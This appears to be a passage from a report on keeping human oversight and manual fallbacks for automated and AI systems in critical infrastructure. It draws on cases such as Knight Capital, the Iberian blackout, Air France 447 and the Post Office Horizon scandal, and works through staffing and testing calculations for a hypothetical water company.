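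Engineers have long known a similar problem in large computer systems, called grey failure, in which a component only partly works. Shelby argues that AI makes grey failure normal. The mechanism is convincing, but the paper gives no count of real failures, so its frequency is unknown.

How quickly an owner can catch the problem depends on how soon the right answer becomes known. A water company can compare yesterday's demand forecast with yesterday's meter readings every morning. A lender may wait a year to learn which borrowers stop paying. If it makes 1,000 loans a month and the share that go bad rises from 3 to 6 per cent, it will have made 12,000 loans before the first clear evidence arrives, and about 360 more of them will go bad than at the old rate. The lender could have its staff assess a random sample of applications by hand each month, without seeing the machine's scores, and investigate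 if their assessments increasingly differ from those scores.

The owner also needs to decide in advance when control will revert to a system without AI, and CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to set thresholds for this. The water company could return to its old fixed-rule program whenever the forecast is wrong by more than 8 per cent on three days in a row. The old program would cost more in electricity, but it wouldn't depend on the forecast.

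### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, set out to install new software on the eight servers that sent out its orders. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

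Power Peg split a customer's order into many smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they added up to the full amount. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, and Power Peg kept trading past the full amount. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Power Peg made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, in the shares of 154 companies. Knight lost over $460 million and needed a rescue by outside investors within days.

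People could have stopped this in 45 minutes, which is a long time by cockpit standards. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Engineers then guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which left all eight running Power Peg.

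Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic loss limit of $10 million would have halted trading after a minute and saved about $450 million. A person with one switch and clear permission to use it would have saved about $410 million even after hesitating for five minutes. Knight's staff had to work out what was wrong before they could decide what to turn off, whereas a preset limit can stop trading before anyone knows the cause.

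These sums assume that the loss grew evenly, but much of it came from closing the positions afterwards, so a limit on losses might have triggered late. A limit on holdings would have triggered sooner. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, at an average of $2.5 million a second. The account involved had a $2 million limit, which Power Peg would have exceeded within the first second, but the limit was not connected to the software sending the orders.

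Limits also halt trading when nothing is wrong. If a firm's limit caused ten needless halts a year at $100,000 each, it would cost $1 million a year. It would still pay for itself if the yearly chance of a failure like Knight's were above about 1 in 450.

### The Flash Crash and circuit breakers

A circuit breaker does the same for a whole market, halting it automatically when a measured limit is crossed. One such halt came during the American share crash of 6 May 2010, which the two federal market regulators described in a joint report that September. An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

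High trading volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but part of that afternoon's volume came from fast trading programs passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Futures fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Researchers still dispute how much of the fall this program caused.

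At 2.45 pm the futures exchange's computers detected that the next trades could push the price down too far and paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to work out what was happening in the market, but it broke the cycle of programs reacting to each other and gave new buy orders time to arrive.

The pause covered only futures. Many shares kept falling for another 15 minutes, and some traded at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators responded by adding automatic pauses for individual shares.

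A single recovery after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it, and a badly designed circuit breaker can worsen a sell-off. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its share markets after a 5 per cent fall and closed them for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the limit was reached, and the market closed early twice in four days. The authorities then suspended the rule.

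A market can pause trading for five seconds because this harms hardly anyone, but doing nothing for five seconds is much more dangerous on a power grid.

### The Iberian blackout: machines too quick and people too slow

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. People often blame such events on too much automation or too little, and the report contains evidence of both.

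The problem was the voltage. On an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down, so losing that equipment lets the voltage rise. Relays disconnect power stations when the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can destroy their machinery.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides that accompanied the report, gives the sequence:

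| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were all out |

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that the plants near Granada had been absorbing reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage rose at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too. ENTSO-E describes this as a cascade of overvoltage disconnections, so its report confirms that automatic action spread the failure.

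Some of these relays acted when they shouldn't have. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections violated the applicable requirements, and pv magazine reports that some plants had set their protection below the regulatory limits. Near Granada, the main line was at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit of 420, but the relay measured the voltage on the other side of a transformer.

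Removing the relays would be a mistake, because generators could burn out and the grid would then take far longer to restart. The fault was in how people chose the settings. A needless disconnection costs the owner of a single plant an afternoon's sales, but it may start a blackout across the grid. Someone responsible for the whole network therefore has to check how the worst thing a relay could do would affect the grid, and whether the installed relays match the rules.

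The report also confirms that manual switching was slow. Spain controls voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and its operators connected and disconnected them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, connecting reactors helped steady the voltage until 12:32. By then about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was swinging low.

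EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions by grid operators on the morning of the blackout. Once the fast voltage rise began at 12:32:00, operators had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection of generation. The second came 19 seconds later, and the third within about a second of that. Someone switching by hand might just have had time to act before the first disconnection, but not between the second and third.

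It is less clear whether automatic reactors would have prevented the blackout. Albustami and Taha cite the report's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, and that only equipment that adjusts continuously, such as generators with voltage control, could have limited the voltage rise in that time. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already argued that its reactors worked correctly and could not replace the control that power stations were supposed to provide. EPRI counters that automatic reactor switching is effective and little used in Spain. Red Eléctrica runs the reactors, and Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for EPRI's review, so each argument serves the interests of those who made or funded it.

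The final report finds fault with both. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when they cut output by about 500 megawatts in the last minute, they also absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Several conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required. One of the panel's 49 members was from Red Eléctrica, but experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

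Accounts differ on what the final ENTSO-E report on the Iberian blackout advises about reactors. Power Magazine says grid operators should control them automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes only a detailed study and perhaps a common European approach. A reactor owner elsewhere needn't wait for either, because its engineers can already time how long it takes to connect a reactor by hand and compare that with how fast the voltage can rise.

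Another automatic system worked as designed but didn't help. When frequency fell, relays cut off blocks of customers, which is the right response to a power shortage. But this failure had begun with high voltage, and EPRI notes that cutting off customers can raise the voltage further.

### What the CISA guidance and Article 14 ask for

The guidance published on 3 December 2025 by CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies gives owners four principles. Owners should understand AI and its risks, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Under the second principle, an owner should first ask whether established technology would meet the need.

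The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is in the loop. Their reason is that "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also recommend that:

- the system can revert to conventional automation or manual control
- data flows out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network
- operators can disable AI features that arrive inside a supplier's product
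- logs record the AI's actions under an identity of their own

The guidance is voluntary, and it is much easier to follow for slow tasks than for fast ones. Both of its worked examples are about predicting when equipment needs maintenance, where an engineer has days to consider the advice. For AI that changes control logic directly, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, a second source of sensor data and points at which a person must step in, but they don't explain how a person could step in when the action takes half a second.

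Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is law but doesn't yet apply, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, resist automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it), and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

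These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Shelby describes a provisional deal made that May to postpone them, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect in July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

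The Act would have done little about the failures above. MCAS, Power Peg, the futures-selling program and the Spanish relays all seem to have followed rules that people wrote, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out such rules. CISA and its partners say owners may apply their guidance to conventional automation too, which makes more sense, because stopping a pump has the same consequences whatever kind of program does it.

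### Whether people can oversee machines at these speeds

Human oversight often can't work if it means approving or stopping each action. Boeing's four-second response time was for a trained pilot whose hands were already on the controls, and even a test pilot needed more than ten seconds. An operator watching 120 stations would be slower. As a rule of thumb, an owner should expect no help from a person in the first half-minute, even if the procedure requires it, unless people have responded faster in repeated unannounced drills.

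Approval can also fail when decisions are slow but numerous. If each of the company's stations needs one change an hour, that makes 2,880 changes a day, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. A lone operator would have 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the operator can check only a quarter of them and must approve the rest unchecked. The company would do better to let routine changes go ahead without approval and send the operator the 50 or so most unusual ones.

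People can still oversee fast actions by setting limits beforehand, watching for signs that the process is nearing those limits, and reviewing logs afterwards. Albustami and Taha's method helps with the watching by calculating whether the next disconnection or switching action would push other plants' relays past their settings. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. No control room has used it yet, but its warnings could reach operators while they still had minutes to act.

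Article 14 appears to allow this approach, because oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as permitting fully automated operation, with built-in limits that the system can't override. The stop button needs more thought, because a safe halt differs between systems. For a pumping schedule, it may mean leaving the pumps as they are. Switching off surge protection leaves the pipe exposed, so there the button should hand control to a simple mechanical valve.

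The same reading would apply to a grid crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen want people in command when events go beyond what the machine was trained for, which is sensible when restoring power over several hours. But the collapse in Spain took about a minute and a half, so any limits people wanted to set had to be in place before it began.

The water company could therefore let its software change pumping schedules without approval, but put a separate, simple device between the software and the pumps. The device would let the software shut down no more than ten stations an hour, the most that technicians can restart in that time. An eleventh would need an operator's approval. The limit must not apply to surge protection. If a power cut sent surges through 40 stations at once, a limit of ten would leave 30 pipes unprotected, so the surge-protection controllers need a different safeguard, such as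 the second pressure sensor.

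## Keeping people able to take over

A device that limits the software to stopping ten stations an hour leaves two jobs to people. An operator has to decide whether an eleventh station should stop, and technicians have to restart the first ten. In the first year of automated control, the staff would probably do both jobs well, because they ran the pumps themselves until recently. By the eighth year, the operator may have watched the software make thousands of sound decisions without having made any, and some technicians may never have started a pump by hand.

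### Why automation makes taking over harder

In the best-known analysis of this problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they understand well enough. People are left with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge thought automation made people worse at both.

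Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer was installed because it makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, the operator can't check those decisions as the computer makes them.

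Taking over is even harder. A practised operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsiness. They also start with little idea of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that. The machine has probably failed because something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal running requires.

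These problems can go unnoticed for years while a plant still has its first operators, who learned the process by running it themselves, as their successors did not. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise on a real fault.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Some operators would do so willingly. At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers stayed. She also sorted failures by how quickly they require a response. If people have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the process down themselves. If they have only seconds, a machine must respond, and if no machine can do so reliably and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build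 the process.

### Norman's case for better feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted most of this diagnosis but thought the fault lay in how little information people got about what the machines were doing. In 1985, for example, an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

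Norman asked readers to imagine the same flight with a first officer at the controls instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the captain would have started looking for the reason while the problem was still small. The captain has handed over the flying in both cases, and the difference is whether the captain hears about the problem early.

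He also gave a case that did not involve automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain, who seldom answered callouts anyway, became incapacitated during the approach and the first officer failed to realise it. United Airlines had tested similar situations in a simulator by having captains pretend to be incapacitated, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

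Feedback is harder to provide than this suggests. In a third case, from 1987, fuel was pouring out of one wing, and the autopilot was keeping the aircraft level by turning the control wheel in full view of three crew members. None of them noticed the wheel until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the flight in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer missed the wheel again, although he had read the report of the original incident. Adding more alarms wouldn't have solved the problem either, because crews already had too many unreliable ones. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that commented on its own work as a good colleague would.

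Norman concluded that automation should become either less or more intelligent, because machines in between do the normal work well and then fail without explanation. He restated this in a later essay about cars, saying that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

Bainbridge would probably have agreed about feedback, since she had warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". But feedback doesn't replace practice, because a pilot who has a perfect explanation of the fault still has to fly the aircraft. The water company needs both. If a main is leaking, its software may keep the tank at the right level by running the pumps a fifth longer every day, and a screen that shows only the level will look normal. Showing pump hours next to the level would reveal the leak, but someone would still have to know which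 valve to close.

### What experiments found about attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the claim about watching in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a simple computer flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

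After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. But they caught failures very efficiently with either kind of routine when watching was their only task. Inattention therefore seems to depend on having other work to do, as operators in most control rooms have. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought a person could concentrate, and a plant may run for months between faults.

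A planned exercise can keep people alert without misleading them about how often the machine is wrong. The result might also suggest making automation fail now and then, but Bainbridge had already rejected that idea because operators would stop trusting the system.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found the same inattention in novices and experts and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. It also found that automation bias, which likewise leads people to miss problems the machine fails to flag, affects experts too and isn't prevented by teamwork, training or instruction. A company can train its technicians to start pumps, but it shouldn't expect a course to make its operators vigilant.

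### Which skills pilots keep

Skill fades unevenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator, removing the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon.

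The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. During the arrival, they missed 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on and 5 of 48 when flying by hand, a difference small enough to be chance. They did worst with only some of the automation on. After abandoning a landing, pilots who steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle on missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves.

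Keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer went much worse:

| Task | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. The pilots could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

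The researchers also switched off the warnings that normally identify a failed instrument and gave each pilot false airspeed readings. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, and 15 eventually worked out what it was. But 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

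The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand, so it can't prove that automation caused the errors. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences between pilots. Perhaps pilots keep the skill only if they follow along while the computer navigates. Or some pilots may just be less attentive, with or without a computer.

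The pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots who went four months without flying kept their hand skills, but their memory for procedures faded. Similarly, a technician at the water company who can still turn the right handle may no longer know which station to go to first.

### Colonoscopy after AI

In medicine, the newest evidence comes from doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

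In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

It would be a worrying loss of skill if AI caused it, but the centres got busier at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the biggest falls, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. The number of advanced adenomas per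 examination didn't change.

Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience seem unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused when working without the AI. If so, more training would do little, and the remedy would be to change how the doctors use the AI.

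Venet Osmani, a clinical AI specialist, similarly cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. The Polish researchers have called for randomised trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial, examines the question in doctors of differing experience and measures how often they find a polyp of 5 millimetres or more. It still describes the evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skill as scarce.

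### Air France 447

False airspeed readings like those in the simulator had already led to the crash of a real aircraft. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The times below are in Universal Time and come from the French investigators' 2012 final report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:02 | The captain leaves to rest, and two co-pilots fly on at 35,000 feet |
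| 2:10 | Ice crystals block the airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnects. One co-pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. The aircraft climbs and slows, and the stall warning sounds |
| 2:11 | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet, stalls and begins to fall. The captain returns about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The nose is still up and the aircraft is dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute |
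| 2:12 | The three pilots can't make sense of their instruments. When the co-pilot lowers the nose, the stall warning comes back |
| 2:13 | The co-pilot mentions that he has been pulling back for some time, and the captain tells him not to climb |
| 2:14 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The blockage cleared and the airspeed readings returned within about a minute, and the crew could probably have kept flying level by leaving the nose and engine power roughly where they were. But one of the co-pilots had to take over by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft needs gentle handling, and neither had trained to do so. The A330's computers would normally have stopped him from stalling the aircraft, but that protection depends on airspeed readings and had stopped working when the probes were blocked.

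The aircraft also gave the pilots very poor feedback. The computers treated readings below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the stall warning, so it stopped when the aircraft was flying slowest. Lowering the nose, the correct response, raised the speed enough to bring the warning back. The two sidesticks moved independently, so the other co-pilot couldn't feel his colleague pulling back.

This accident supports both Bainbridge and Norman. The investigators also found more than a dozen earlier cases of lost airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft in which the crews kept control, so the accident doesn't show that pilots can't take over in cruise. An owner should still ask what would happen if the least prepared crew on the roster had to take over at night, with the captain out of the room.

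### Ukraine and Norsk Hydro

People have taken over successfully when they had more time and had kept the means to do it. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company watched a cursor move across the screen by itself and open circuit breakers. Attackers had stolen passwords and were using the company's control software. The attack hit three regional companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also disabled the devices that carried commands to some of the substations, so operators couldn't close those breakers from the control room.

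Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Customers had power again within about six hours, although parts of the network stayed under manual control for months. The companies had kept breakers that could be operated on site and enough people nearby who knew how to operate them, probably partly because they had modernised less than utilities elsewhere. They were also lucky that the attackers had opened switches rather than destroyed transformers, which can take many months to replace.

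A slower emergency began on 19 March 2019, when ransomware (software that scrambles files so that attackers can demand payment) spread worldwide through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. A smelter can't stop for long because the metal in its pots solidifies, so the company kept its smelters going by running them more manually. The division that presses aluminium into parts did much worse. It ran at about half its usual output in the first days, and one of its units almost stopped.

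Staff worked from printed orders, and at some plants retired workers came back to help run them the old way. The company also had backup copies of its data, so it could rebuild its systems instead of paying the attackers. The attack still cost it more than $70 million.

Norsk Hydro had kept manual controls, usable records and people who remembered running the plant on paper, but it still had those people partly by accident of timing. Ten or fifteen years later, nobody could have phoned such a colleague. Most of the people in these cases also didn't have to act instantly. A crew that needs an hour to find the right breaker can still restore a town's electricity, whereas the Air France crew had less than five minutes in all. The controllers who landed aircraft during the 2026 ground stop also had little time, but they were doing their everyday work with whichever radios and radar still functioned.

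### How many people a fallback needs

The water company's ten technicians can restart all 120 stations in twelve hours on an ordinary day. Running the stations by hand for days afterwards takes many more people, because somebody has to keep switching pumps on and off to match demand. Suppose a two-person crew can look after six neighbouring stations. The company then needs:

120 stations ÷ 6 = 20 crews

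20 crews × 2 people × 3 shifts = 120 people

If only 48 people have the training and none of them takes a day off, each shift has 16 people, or eight crews, who can run 48 stations. That is 40 per cent of the network, serving 400,000 of the company's one million customers. If each person works five days in seven, staffing the whole network takes 168 trained people, and 48 can keep only five crews on each shift, enough for 30 stations.

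The engineers may find a better arrangement. If the pumps can deliver twice the ordinary demand, each station needs to run only half the time. A crew could spend six hours filling the tanks at one group of six stations, then move to a second group while the first draws on its tanks. Eight crews could then serve 96 stations, ignoring travel time. The company would be wise to find out whether the pumps are big enough before it needs them.

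Shelby's rule for plans that fail such calculations is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He counts a manual fallback only if the owner has people to carry it out who can still do the work without the machine and do it often enough to keep the skill. Otherwise he calls it fictional and says the owner should classify the automation as essential to the service. He warns that a firm whose AI assistant is backed up by a call centre may be tempted to shrink the call centre because the assistant works so well.

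The water company's fallback would therefore work for 40 per cent of its customers. The £2 million a year that the board had set aside comes to nearly £17,000 for each of 120 people. That wouldn't pay full-time salaries, but it might cover practice days and call-out pay for employees who spend most of the year repairing pipes or reading meters.

### Testing by taking the automation away

The only convincing evidence that people can take over is that they have done so recently. An owner can get it with a withdrawal test:

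1. Set an impact tolerance, such as "no customer goes without water for more than two hours".
2. Pick safe conditions: one district, full tanks, a mild night, and someone ready to switch the software back on.
3. Withdraw the automation without telling the crews which night it will be.
4. Measure how long people take to notice, arrive and restart the pumps, and write down every mistake.
5. Repair whatever held them up, then repeat the test under harder conditions.

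Suppose the test shows that a technician needs 75 minutes for each station instead of 60. If the whole network failed, ten technicians would have restarted 90 stations by the time full tanks ran out. The other 30 stations serve 250,000 people, and the last of them would wait three hours for water, which breaches the tolerance. The notes show that technicians lost ten minutes per station looking for keys and reading diagrams that no longer matched the pipes. New locks and diagrams cut the time to 65 minutes. The technicians would then restart 110 stations before the tanks emptied and the last ten an hour later, which is within the tolerance on an ordinary day. They would still miss it in a heatwave, so the board would have to find more technicians or admit that its tolerance doesn't cover summer.

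Tests need safe conditions because a test can cause a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. Before the explosion, staff had disabled safety systems and let the reactor become unstable.

A few successful tests don't prove much, and a test in one district can't show what happens when 120 stations stop at once and every crew needs the same radio channel. The owner learns most from tests that go badly, so managers should be careful not to punish people for a bad result.

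Financial regulators already require a version of this. British rules, as Shelby describes them, make firms identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and show that they can stay within it under "severe but plausible" disruption. The transition period ended in 2025, and the FCA has said the rules cover AI like any other technology. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The most important firms must also undergo simulated attacks at least every three years.

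Neither set of rules applies to a water company, but its board could adopt them voluntarily. The British approach lets firms set their own tolerances, so a water company worried about failing a test could choose a generous limit or a mild scenario. Publishing the tolerance would help, because customers could then object to it.

Testing whether people can take over is hardest for grid operators, because they can't black out a country to see whether they could restart it. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. A few can start without it, for example by using a diesel generator or water from a dam, which engineers call a black start. Operators use such a station to energise a line, connect a small block of customers, and start the next station. Each block must be small enough not to lower the grid's frequency too much, and after a long outage it may draw far more power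 than usual because heaters and fridges all come on together.

So they test the parts of a restoration separately. NERC's restoration standard requires a test of each black-start unit at least every three calendar years, and operators must verify the whole plan, by simulation if they choose, at least every five. Field staff with special restoration tasks must get at least two hours of training every two calendar years, which seems very little for something they may do once in a career. In Great Britain, the system operator must be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. That is an impact tolerance for the entire country, but only a real event such as the Iberian blackout tests a restoration from beginning to end.

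### A second machine in place of people

An owner could install a second, simpler machine to take over instead of a person. Bainbridge thought there was no alternative for failures that unfold in seconds. Even when there is more time, simple machines have advantages over technicians. They don't forget or daydream, and 120 of them can act at the same moment.

At each water station, a float switch could start the pump when the tank falls to a third full and stop it at nine-tenths. The switch needs no network or forecast, and it would work even if the main software had crashed, was giving wrong commands or was under an attacker's control. It would run the pump even when electricity is expensive, but only in an emergency.

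A device that waits years to act can break without anyone noticing, though. If each switch has a chance *f* of failing in a year, and staff test it every *T* years, then on average:

share of switches out of order ≈ *f* × *T* ÷ 2

If each switch has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year and is tested yearly, an average of 2.5 per cent will be out of order at any time, or three stations out of 120. Monthly testing would cut that to about 0.2 per cent. These figures leave out failures that affect many switches at once, such as those caused by a faulty batch or a hard frost.

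The switch also responds only to the level in the tank, so it will keep pumping even if a main bursts or the supply is contaminated. A backup that Airbus offered airlines has a similar limit. It estimates airspeed from the angle of attack, which helps when ice blocks the airspeed probes, but angle-of-attack sensors can freeze too. Backup machines cover the failures their designers anticipated, and people are there to handle the others.

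A board that won't pay to train 120 people is still better off with float switches than with a written plan that relies on crews it doesn't have. With the switches, three crews on each shift, or 18 people in all, could run the few stations whose switches had failed and deal with any burst mains. The company already has 48 trained people, and it could spend less of their practice time on starting pumps and more on diagnosing faults, the skill that the 747 pilots had lost.

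## Making automated official decisions correctable

When a water company's pumps stop, a whole district loses water and people call within the hour. If its billing software charges 200 households for water they never used, the error is harder to notice because the taps still run. Each household sees only its own bill and may well blame a leak, and the company has little reason to doubt figures that bring in money.

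When automated systems make mistaken decisions about people's money or rights, the harm tends to reach people one at a time. Each of them has to realise that the decision is wrong, find proof and persuade the organisation that made it, which may defend its computer system for years. To find these mistakes, someone has to compare the decisions with the facts. A withdrawal test wouldn't help, since switching off the billing software for a night shows only that bills can be delayed.

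### False shortfalls at the Post Office

Self-employed subpostmasters run most of Britain's post office branches. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and worked out how much money the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the difference was a shortfall.

Some shortfalls existed only in the accounts. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer to a smaller outlet. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the transfer four times. The accounts showed £32,000 at the outlet, £24,000 more than she had taken there. Fujitsu's engineers could also alter a branch's records remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

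The Post Office assumed that Horizon's figure was right, so if the cash wasn't in the safe, someone must have taken it. Its contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses, and many paid from their savings. Others signed the accounts as correct because they couldn't open the next day otherwise. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, then charged them with false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, said that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft.

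Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had this problem. The Post Office could have compared their complaints, but a subpostmaster in one village had no way of knowing that another, 200 miles away, had the same problem.

### The presumption that computers work

Until April 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this rule was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and Parliament repealed it. Courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office was still installing Horizon when the change took effect.

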